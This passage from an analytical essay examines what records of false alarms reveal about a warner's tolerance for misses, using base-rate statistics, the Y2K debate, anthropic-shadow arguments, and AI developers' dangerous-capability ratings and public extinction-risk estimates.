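Stephenson works out what happens to the value of warnings as the base rate approaches zero. He assumes that the base rate is the same on every occasion and that events are independent. The loss from a miss, L, also can't grow without limit, so the cost-loss ratio can't fall to zero. Once events are rare enough, the base rate is therefore below the cost-loss ratio, and never protecting is cheaper on average than always protecting. Warnings reduce the expected loss below that of never protecting only if

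alarms per event < hit rate/(cost-loss ratio).

This rearranges the earlier condition that the success ratio must exceed the cost-loss ratio. It means the share of occasions with an alarm must fall towards zero as the base rate does. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and a hit rate of 80%, a warner can raise almost eight alarms per event and still be worth heeding.

Stephenson concludes that worthwhile warnings of vanishingly rare events must be much less frequent than the events. This holds only if the hit rate also falls to zero, which he considers typical of extreme hazards because forecasts and outcomes become almost unrelated at the extremes. If the hit rate were 1%, for example, the warner could raise at most one alarm for every ten events. A warner who could still foresee most of the events would not face this limit.

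Stephenson's conclusion also depends on the limit on L. If an event happens once in 10,000 occasions and its loss is 100,000 times the cost of protection, always protecting is cheaper than never protecting, and the conclusion doesn't yet apply. We therefore can't call someone irrational for raising many alarms about a very rare catastrophe without knowing how large they think the loss would be.

Stephenson also studies how much the total loss varies. As the base rate falls, the variance of the total loss divided by its average approaches L, and the standard deviation divided by the average approaches one over the square root of the expected number of events. If 1,000 occasions contain 0.01 events on average, the standard deviation is ten times the average loss. Almost every such record would contain no event, and the rare exception would contain an enormous loss. The losses in one record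 are therefore weak evidence of whether the warner chose a good threshold.

Stephenson also finds that a warner must accept extra false alarms to limit its worst total losses rather than its average loss, and that these extra alarms matter more as events become rarer. An outsider who assumes that the warner is minimising its average loss is therefore most likely to make a large error about the rarest events.

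### Alarms with no known outcome

Other records are hard to interpret because nobody can tell whether some of the alarms were right. Suppose a warner has raised 20 alarms, of which 2 proved true, 8 proved false and 10 are still open.

| Treatment of the 10 open alarms | Success ratio | K is at least |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 2/20 = 0.10 | 9 |
| Left out | 2/10 = 0.20 | 4 |
| All true | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.67 |

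An outsider who knows nothing about the open alarms can defend only the last row, or a minimum of 0.28 after allowing for chance. The middle row assumes that open alarms come true as often as settled ones, and whether they do depends on why they are open.

### Alarms without a deadline

"A wolf will come" has no deadline, so quiet nights can't prove it false. If the boy raises 10 alarms of this kind and two come true, the other eight stay open. Counting only the settled alarms would give him a success ratio of 100% and make him look as if he never raised a false alarm.

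An analyst can impose a deadline afterwards, but the lower limit on K depends on the deadline chosen. If 2 of 20 alarms come true within a year and 6 within ten years, the limit is 9 with the one-year deadline and 2.3 with the ten-year one. Each figure refers to a different threshold, because a warner who acts on a 10% chance of an event this year may be acting on a much higher chance of one this decade. The analyst needs to know which period the warner had in mind.

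Waiting still provides some evidence. If the warner gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the period, then after five years without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining five falls to 33%. But this calculation starts from the warner's probability, so it can't show whether that probability was reasonable.

### Disputes over what counts as the event

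Warnings about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, had one of the clearest deadlines of any public warning, yet people still disagree about whether they were right. Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes predictions ranging from computer failures and severe economic damage to the end of the world as people knew it.

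Some computers failed on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, faults in local emergency telephone services and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee knew of hundreds of problems but found that none had caused serious disruption. Warnings of computer faults were therefore right and warnings of economic collapse were wrong, but a warning that "Y2K will be serious" could be counted as either.

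Even with an agreed definition, an accurate count would have required honest reporting. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise faults they could quietly fix. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

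### Events that the alarm prevented

Suppose 10 of the boy's 20 alarms concern wolves that would have attacked if nobody had responded, and the villagers drive away 8 of them. The boy's true success ratio is 0.5, but only 2 attacks follow his 20 alarms, so the observed ratio is 0.1. An outsider would conclude that K was at least 9, but the true ratio implies only that it was at least 1.

To correct the figure, we divide the observed success ratio by the share of events that the response failed to prevent.

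| Share of events prevented | Success ratio if nobody had responded | K is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 20% | 4 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 100% | 0 |

If the outsider has no idea how well the villagers' response works, the alarms don't set any positive lower limit on K.

Prevention also makes the warner look less skilled, because it removes hits from the record but not misses. Nobody responds to a silence, so every event that follows one is recorded. If this boy also missed two wolves, he foresaw 10 of 12, or 83%, but the villagers would count two hits and two misses, or 50%. If his alarms always let the villagers prevent the attack, the only attacks on record would be the ones he missed. Attacks would then follow silences more often than alarms, and a warner with excellent judgement would appear to have no consistent threshold.

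### Did the repairs prevent a Y2K disaster?

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of worldwide preparations at about US$300 billion, while Quiggin puts it at up to US$500 billion. The Senate committee estimated US spending at $100 billion and judged that it had been necessary. Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, argues that most of the money was wasted. He points out that supporters of the repairs could always credit a quiet outcome to them, and that nobody carried out a serious evaluation afterwards.

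His main evidence is that those who prepared little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and countries in eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many schools and small businesses made no repairs. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, these groups should have suffered badly.

Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* disputed the claim that the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million. It cited the consultancy GartnerGroup's view that this figure covered only the running costs of national co-ordination. The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries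 that started late had learned from the leaders and made many repairs in the last two months of 1999. Some countries had set their computers' clocks back.

Quiggin replies that low dependence on technology can't explain Italy, where computers were widely used. By the usual account, the countries with the oldest systems should have been most at risk. He also doubts that latecomers could have learned so much from others if the problem required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices. And if copying worked so well, Australia could have done the same.

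The strongest evidence against the warners comes from their alarms about unprepared countries. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year because it thought those countries had prepared too little. Repairs in Britain or America can't explain why those warnings proved wrong, although late repairs in Italy and Germany might partly explain it.

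Tests of computer chips also give evidence about the danger, because engineers can run them without waiting for the new year. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of the chips embedded in other equipment would fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. If the tested chips had not been repaired, the danger from embedded chips was always far smaller than people had feared.

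Some sceptics had also made predictions before 2000. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that, as 1999 passed without serious incidents, they predicted a non-event even for schools, businesses and countries that had done little to prepare. GartnerGroup had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, and Quiggin argues that because no critical system had failed by then, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. Zero was a reasonable single guess but not an upper limit. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the absence of critical failures in 1999 was compatible with an expected five or six in 2000, even if failures were independent.

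The comparisons and chip tests are good evidence that the more extreme warnings exaggerated the danger. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if large banks and governments had left their old systems alone, and they don't show how the warners weighed misses against false alarms. The Senate committee defended the spending partly because the consequences of inaction were "too dire", which is an argument for acting even if disaster is unlikely. If it had put the chance of disaster at 5%, it would have expected a quiet new year 19 times out of 20. The thousands of warnings were also all about the same new year, so there was only one outcome to test them against.

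### Events that leave no one to record them

A fatal event can destroy the evidence that it happened. Suppose 100 villages each ignore a single warning of a flood that would destroy them. If 30% of the warnings are right, 70 villages survive, and a historian who visits them will find 70 false alarms and no correct warnings. A list of all 100 villages made beforehand would show that 30 were missing.

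Human extinction would leave no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the idea with two probabilities: P, the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q, the chance that humans survive it or still evolve afterwards.

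Suppose P is 20% and Q is 50%. Of 100 planets, 80 have no catastrophe, 10 have one and keep their observers, and 10 have one and lose them. Observers remain on 90 planets, and only 10 of those, or 11%, have had a catastrophe. Anyone who treated that 11% as the true risk would underestimate it by almost half. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies similar reasoning to the history of life. It argues that life's survival on Earth for almost four billion years doesn't alone show that such disasters are rare, and it proposes an upper limit on their frequency that avoids this problem.

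Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines someone who knows how often volcanic eruptions are fatal and wants to learn how often they happen. His argument works as follows for a history of 20 generations with two eruptions, neither fatal.

1. For any value of P, we can calculate the chance of two eruptions in 20 generations, just as we would calculate the chance of two heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin.
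2. Given two eruptions, the chance that life survived both is Q².
3. Q² is the same whatever P is, so it can't favour one value of P over another.
4. The evidence about P is therefore the same as it would be for the coin, and it favours values near 2/20, or 10%.

Thomas accepts that, if we take survival for granted, the observed frequency understates the true one. But a planet's observers are more likely to survive if P is low, so their survival is evidence that P is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel. The example of the 100 planets leaves out the second effect because it fixes P at 20% from the start. Observers who don't know P should account for both effects.

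He compares the mistake to misreading a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out centenarians, the fact that none has died of a heart attack reveals little about what they eat, but their survival would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them at random when they were young. The historian who visits only surviving villages is like the researcher who seeks out centenarians. Thomas argues that someone estimating the risk to their own planet should treat its survival as evidence, as an observer watching from Mars would.

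If Thomas is right, 20 independent extinction alarms, none followed by extinction, support the same minimum K of 6.2 as 20 alarms about wolves, under the same assumptions. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the extinction alarms support a much weaker conclusion or none. Neither view provides a hit rate or an upper limit on K.

A related argument dismisses new warnings of apocalypse because all the old ones failed. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, describes one reply, that modern arguments are much more sophisticated. The failures limit the average success rate of past prophets. But many of the old predictions relied on gods, and the failures apply to a new warner only to the extent that its evidence resembles the evidence those prophets used.

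### Making alarms easier to check

A warner can keep its future alarms from staying unresolved by giving each one a deadline. If the event hasn't happened by then, the alarm can be counted as false, though a deadline 50 years away helps little. A deadline also doesn't settle what counts as the event or whether people prevented it, as with Y2K.

Criteria help with the first of those problems if the parties agree on them beforehand. The US centre that monitored the date change to 2000 rated each sector of the economy green, yellow or red, and any incident with a significant impact would have changed the rating. This was better than arguing afterwards about what counted as "serious", but the sectors reported on themselves, and an independent judge with access to the facts would have been more convincing.

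Near misses can add evidence when the events themselves are rare. Suppose none of the boy's 20 alarms led to an attack, but a wolf approached the flock after 6 of them. If one approach in three normally ends in an attack, the success ratio is about 10% and K is at least 9. If one in 30 does, the success ratio is about 1% and K is at least 99. This rate matters as much as the number of approaches, and it is hard to estimate without any attacks. The villagers also need to record approaches on nights when the boy stayed silent, and to define an approach before they know how the night ended. Otherwise the outcome will determine whether they remember a wolf near the fence as a clear warning or a false alarm.

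The most direct way to account for prevention is to compare farms that respond to an alarm with farms that ignore it. Suppose the boy's alarms reach 30 farms, and 20 respond while 10 ignore him. Wolves attack 2 of the farms that responded and 5 of those that didn't. The success ratio without a response is therefore 50%, so K is at least 1. With only 10 farms, the 90% interval for that ratio runs from 22% to 78%, so the lower limit on K could be anywhere from 3.5 down to 0.29.

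Comparing farms that respond to an alarm with farms that don't works best when chance decides which ones respond, because farmers who ignore an alarm may have stronger fences or fewer sheep. Few people would agree to leave some farms unprotected against a grave danger to find out whether the warning was right. Y2K allowed a comparison only because countries and firms chose how much to prepare, which is also why the two sides could argue about it. If a danger would strike everyone at once, there is no unprotected group to observe. The analyst then has to test the mechanism behind the warning, as engineers did with the chips.

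## What can be inferred from warnings about AI

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and sometimes warn the public about what they find. Someone could in principle check these warnings, because they are about what a model can do now. Warnings that AI may cause a catastrophe are about an event that hasn't happened, so an outsider can draw inferences only from what the warner said and did.

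### Developers' warnings about their own models

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rates its models' dangerous abilities under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. Each launch is a decision opportunity, because OpenAI has to decide whether a model needs the safeguards that go with these ratings:

- High in biology means that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.
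- High in cybersecurity means that it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.
- Critical in cybersecurity means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first used the High rating for biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold but was taking a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a similar reason for the company's first High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI issued the warning about its Astra model in two steps, first in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber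 capabilities* (August 2026) and then in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI claimed | What would make the underlying claim false | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might be High in biology | Novices get no meaningful help from it towards severe harm | A laboratory trial of other models found no significant benefit |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High in cybersecurity | It can't automate attacks or the discovery of flaws to the level defined | OpenAI rated later, stronger models High or Critical |
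| 7 August 2026 | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra meets neither of the two Critical criteria | OpenAI ran more tests and rated it Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | The same | OpenAI repeated the rating at release and gave it to two later models |

In the first three rows, OpenAI claimed only that it couldn't rule the ability out. That claim is about OpenAI's evidence and stays true even if the model turns out to be harmless, so the third column tests whether the model has the ability.

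Public accounts often drop the qualification. Fortune (2025) said the High rating meant that ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful assistance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who scored those statements would be scoring stronger claims than the ones in the system cards.

The evidence behind the biology warning was mixed. OpenAI wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that small improvements could together bring a model to that level. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But every model OpenAI tested did worse than the typical expert at correcting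 faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought that the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

### What the ratings reveal about OpenAI's threshold

The cybersecurity record is more useful for inferring a threshold because it includes models that OpenAI did not warn about. OpenAI rated GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High. It then explained the rule behind its first warning. OpenAI uses three tests, which cover finding flaws, carrying out attacks from start to finish, and consistency. It considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

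GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the test that OpenAI associates with this skill, while its successor scored 90%, and the two were equally good at finding flaws. OpenAI raised an alarm about the successor but not about GPT-5.2-Codex. Such different responses to similar models would normally locate the threshold for a warning well. Here they locate it on a scale of test scores, but K depends on the probability that a model with those scores is dangerous, which OpenAI didn't give.

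If OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex had a 5% chance of being High, its K was at least 19, but if it thought the chance was 80%, its K was at least 0.25. The phrase "cannot rule out" is consistent with either estimate. The lack of a warning about GPT-5.2-Codex says little more about K, because a company that considers all three tests necessary would give a model that failed one almost no chance of being High. If OpenAI put that chance at 0.1%, the lack of a warning shows only that its K was at most 999.

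The two levels also lead to different responses, so each has its own K. OpenAI released its High models with extra safeguards. At the Critical level, its rules call for halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and warned users that safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for new monitoring at about 20%. A company could reasonably want more evidence before accepting these delays, interruptions and computing demands than before adding safeguards to a finished product.

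### Later ratings by the same company

A month after the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI rated its GPT-5 reasoning model High in biology, in nearly the same words and again without definitive evidence. It later did the same for its Codex models. These ratings show that OpenAI kept the same policy, but they aren't further evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice.

The value of a confirmation depends on how likely the confirmation would have been if the original warning were wrong. A company that has announced a danger may find it awkward to retract the warning, and it may have commercial reasons to describe its model as powerful. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider gives a warning a 50% chance of being right. If the company would confirm 95% of its correct warnings and 60% of its mistaken ones, its confirmation raises that chance to only 61%. Confirmation from an independent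 laboratory that would confirm 90% of correct warnings and 10% of mistaken ones would raise it to 90%.

Ratings from other companies can share the same weakness. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. It also reports that results on one widely used virology test influenced such decisions. Three warnings that rest on the same test are weaker evidence than three independent warnings.

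The September rating of Astra is better evidence than a repeated rating would be, because OpenAI had run new tests on the same model. OpenAI reported a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worried that Astra might have seen that material in training. It therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

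OpenAI still chose the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, while the published examples cover a browser, an operating system and V8. Outsiders can check part of the evidence, since OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the Critical rating, still based on OpenAI's own judgment.

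OpenAI has since rated two more models Critical. Help Net Security reported the rating of GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, followed in November. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity. Because Mozilla is independent of OpenAI, its judgement makes the rating of GPT-6 Cyber more credible, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model, could do nine months earlier.

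OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of these ratings. That is weak evidence too, because a company that keeps its safeguards has little reason to prove that an old model never needed them. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so future ratings may not be comparable with these.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The biology warning has come closest to an independent test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing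 cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the LLM group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

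Only nine people completed the sequence, so the main result is much better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The table shows how likely four of the nine were to come from the LLM group, given different true effects.

| True effect of LLMs on the odds of completing the sequence | Chance of this split | A 50% belief in this effect, rather than none, falls to |
|---|---|---|
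| None | 25% | |
| 1.4 times the odds | 19% | 43% |
| Twice the odds | 11% | 30% |
| Three times the odds | 4% | 14% |

OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help, which it does not quantify. The trial is fairly strong evidence that the models in it fell short if meaningful help must at least triple a novice's odds, but it provides very little evidence either way if a 40% increase is enough.

The models used in the trial also make the inference harder. At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues don't list ChatGPT agent, the subject of the July warning. OpenAI considered o3 close to the threshold, so the result is somewhat relevant to the agent, but SecureBio had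 found the agent better at research that combines many sources.

The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. Participants had four hours of training with LLMs and eight weeks to work, whereas the experts OpenAI consulted were most worried about a resourceful novice who persists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

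It isn't clear how far the participants' hands-on skills held them back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory notebooks and conversations from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials, but many had requested wrong ones too. Only 29 went on to use the right DNA fragments with the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models explains some of the failures, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

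OpenAI's July warning may have been premature if LLMs in mid-2025 were giving novices bad advice, but it may be right about newer models if they give good advice. A future trial in which novices did far better with 2026 models would support today's ratings, but it wouldn't show that ChatGPT agent deserved its rating.

Tests on a computer gave very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with LLMs had about four times the odds of answering biology questions correctly, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. One of the laboratory trial's researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, but that nobody knew how much this would help a novice in the laboratory. A warning based on computer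 tests can therefore fail to be confirmed by a laboratory trial.

Even a correct rating wouldn't mean that an attack was likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An analyst who counts attacks instead of abilities would be scoring a much rarer event, which the safeguards may have prevented.

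### Public warnings that come with a probability

Most public warnings of catastrophe give no probability. In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the passage and notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence. Amodei's warning gives neither a probability nor a deadline, so it puts no limit on K.

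A few people have estimated the probability of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. He called for government regulation to make companies do more safety research. Amodei said at an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Lists of experts' estimates that circulated in 2024 attribute a figure below 0.01% to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He had told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research would be counterproductive.

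We can infer a lower limit on K when a warner urges action at a stated probability, and an upper limit when the warner opposes it, just as we could from the shepherd boy's single decisions.

| Person | Stated probability | Position | Limit on K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | For regulation | At least 9 if he acts on 10%, or 4 if he acts on 20% |
| Amodei | 25% | For laws on the pace of development | At least 3 |
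| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Against regulating research | At most 9,999 if he acts on 0.01%, and a higher limit for any lower probability |

All three could have the same K. Someone who thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm would act at any probability above about 1%, so they would agree with Hinton if they put the probability at 10% and with LeCun if they put it at 0.01%. The stated probabilities are enough to explain the dispute, so we can't infer from it that Hinton cares more about avoiding catastrophe than LeCun does.

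LeCun's figure also gives no firm upper limit on K. If he really thinks the chance is 0.0001%, opposing regulation shows only that his K is below about a million. We can infer a useful limit on a sceptic's K only if the sceptic opposes action despite thinking the probability isn't tiny.

### What the limits leave out

The limits in the table assume that a warner has one specific action in mind and that the stated probability describes what would happen without it. Neither is clear for these statements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development, more than a year after he gave his 25% estimate. He may have changed it since, and "really, really badly" could include outcomes that such laws wouldn't affect.

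The table shows how much his limit depends on these details. All the assumptions are invented.

| Assumption about the 25% | Limit on K | How many times its cost the action must be worth averting |
|---|---|---|
| It is the chance without new laws, which would remove the danger | At least 3 | 4 |
| It already allows for new laws, and the chance without them is 40% | At least 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Only 5 of the 25 percentage points come from dangers the laws would remove | At least 19 | 20 |
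| The laws would prevent one catastrophe in ten | At least 3 | 40 |

K is the same in the first and last rows because it reflects only how much the action would help. Amodei could therefore have the same K as someone who thinks the catastrophe would be a tenth as bad but the laws would always work.

The size of the action also matters. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. It didn't stop developing them. If Amodei acts on a probability of 25%, his K is at least 3 for a six-week delay but at most 3 for stopping. These limits don't conflict, because the two actions involve different sacrifices and different chances of helping. He may think a company that stopped alone would give up a great deal and barely reduce the danger.

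OpenAI's leaders have also called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play, and it mentions no probability of catastrophe. OpenAI says its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, so it has accepted some loss. But outsiders know neither the probability it acted on nor how much it lost, so they can't work out a K.

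### Do past false alarms show that AI warners are biased?

People who say that AI warners raise too many false alarms could mean that the warners overestimate the danger, or that they warn too readily given how much danger they believe there is. Only the first is a mistake about the facts. Frequent false alarms don't prove that warners overestimate the danger, since someone who correctly estimates a 10% chance of harm and warns each time will raise a false alarm about nine times out of ten.

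To show that a warner overestimates risk, a critic needs more warnings that didn't come true than the stated probabilities would plausibly produce. For a warner who always gives the same probability, the table shows how many independent warnings in a row would have to fail before an accurate warner had less than a 5% chance of such a run.

| Stated probability | Failed alarms needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
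| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

An alarm can be counted as false only after its deadline has passed, and Hinton's warning covers 30 years. If we take 15% as his estimate and spread the danger evenly over that period, there was a 99% chance that the first two years would pass without disaster even if he was right. Repeating the warning in ten interviews wouldn't give a critic more evidence, because all ten concern the same future.

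The critic would also need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. In late 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Within three months they had crossed it, by OpenAI's own precautionary standard. A critic who collected only failed predictions would miss this one, and would miss the laboratory trial by collecting only successes.

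The trial offers some evidence of overestimation, because specialists and experienced forecasters predicted more success than it found. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were for 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, or about 21 and 9 people. The actual numbers were 4 and 5. A dread of misses is less likely to explain this error than it would be to explain an alarm, because a forecast isn't a decision to warn. But the forecasts were too high for both groups, so much of the error may have come from underestimating how hard the laboratory work was. This was also only one trial, and the forecasters didn't decide OpenAI's ratings.

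### Do high stakes justify any number of false alarms?

High stakes can justify many false alarms. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as taking a precaution that prevents it, one correct alarm could justify nearly 10,000 false ones. But the number is finite unless the loss is unlimited or the precaution has no downside, and the Astra rating was followed by delays, extra computing and blocked work.

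A record of false alarms could hardly ever refute this argument. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent alarms would have to prove false before we could be 95% sure that fewer than one in 10,000 is right. The record can't support the argument either, so its defenders need some other reason to think that more than one warning in 10,000 comes true, such as tests of the mechanism or a good record on less extreme dangers.

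Outsiders also need evidence that a warner's alarms separate dangerous cases from safe ones. OpenAI has treated successive recent models as High in biology. If it does so for every new model, the rating amounts to a policy of always taking precautions. That policy may be sensible, but it has to be justified by how dangerous a typical model is, because the ratings don't distinguish one model from another. In cybersecurity, OpenAI cleared several models before it flagged one, so outsiders could eventually check whether the flagged models were more dangerous than the cleared ones.

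False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. If trust kept falling at the rate in Bolton and Katok's experiment, someone who began with a 50% chance of following unusual advice would have about a 13% chance after 20 wrong forecasts. Even someone warning of catastrophe may therefore need to hold back some alarms.

Finally, the stakes can be high on both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may interrupt people who are defending computer systems, and an interruption at the wrong moment could let an attack through. Someone who opposes a long delay in AI development could point to deaths that a faster cure might have prevented. If an enormous possible loss justified an alarm regardless of its probability, it would justify warnings against both acting and waiting. To choose between them, we need to know how likely each loss is and how much the proposed action would change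 it.
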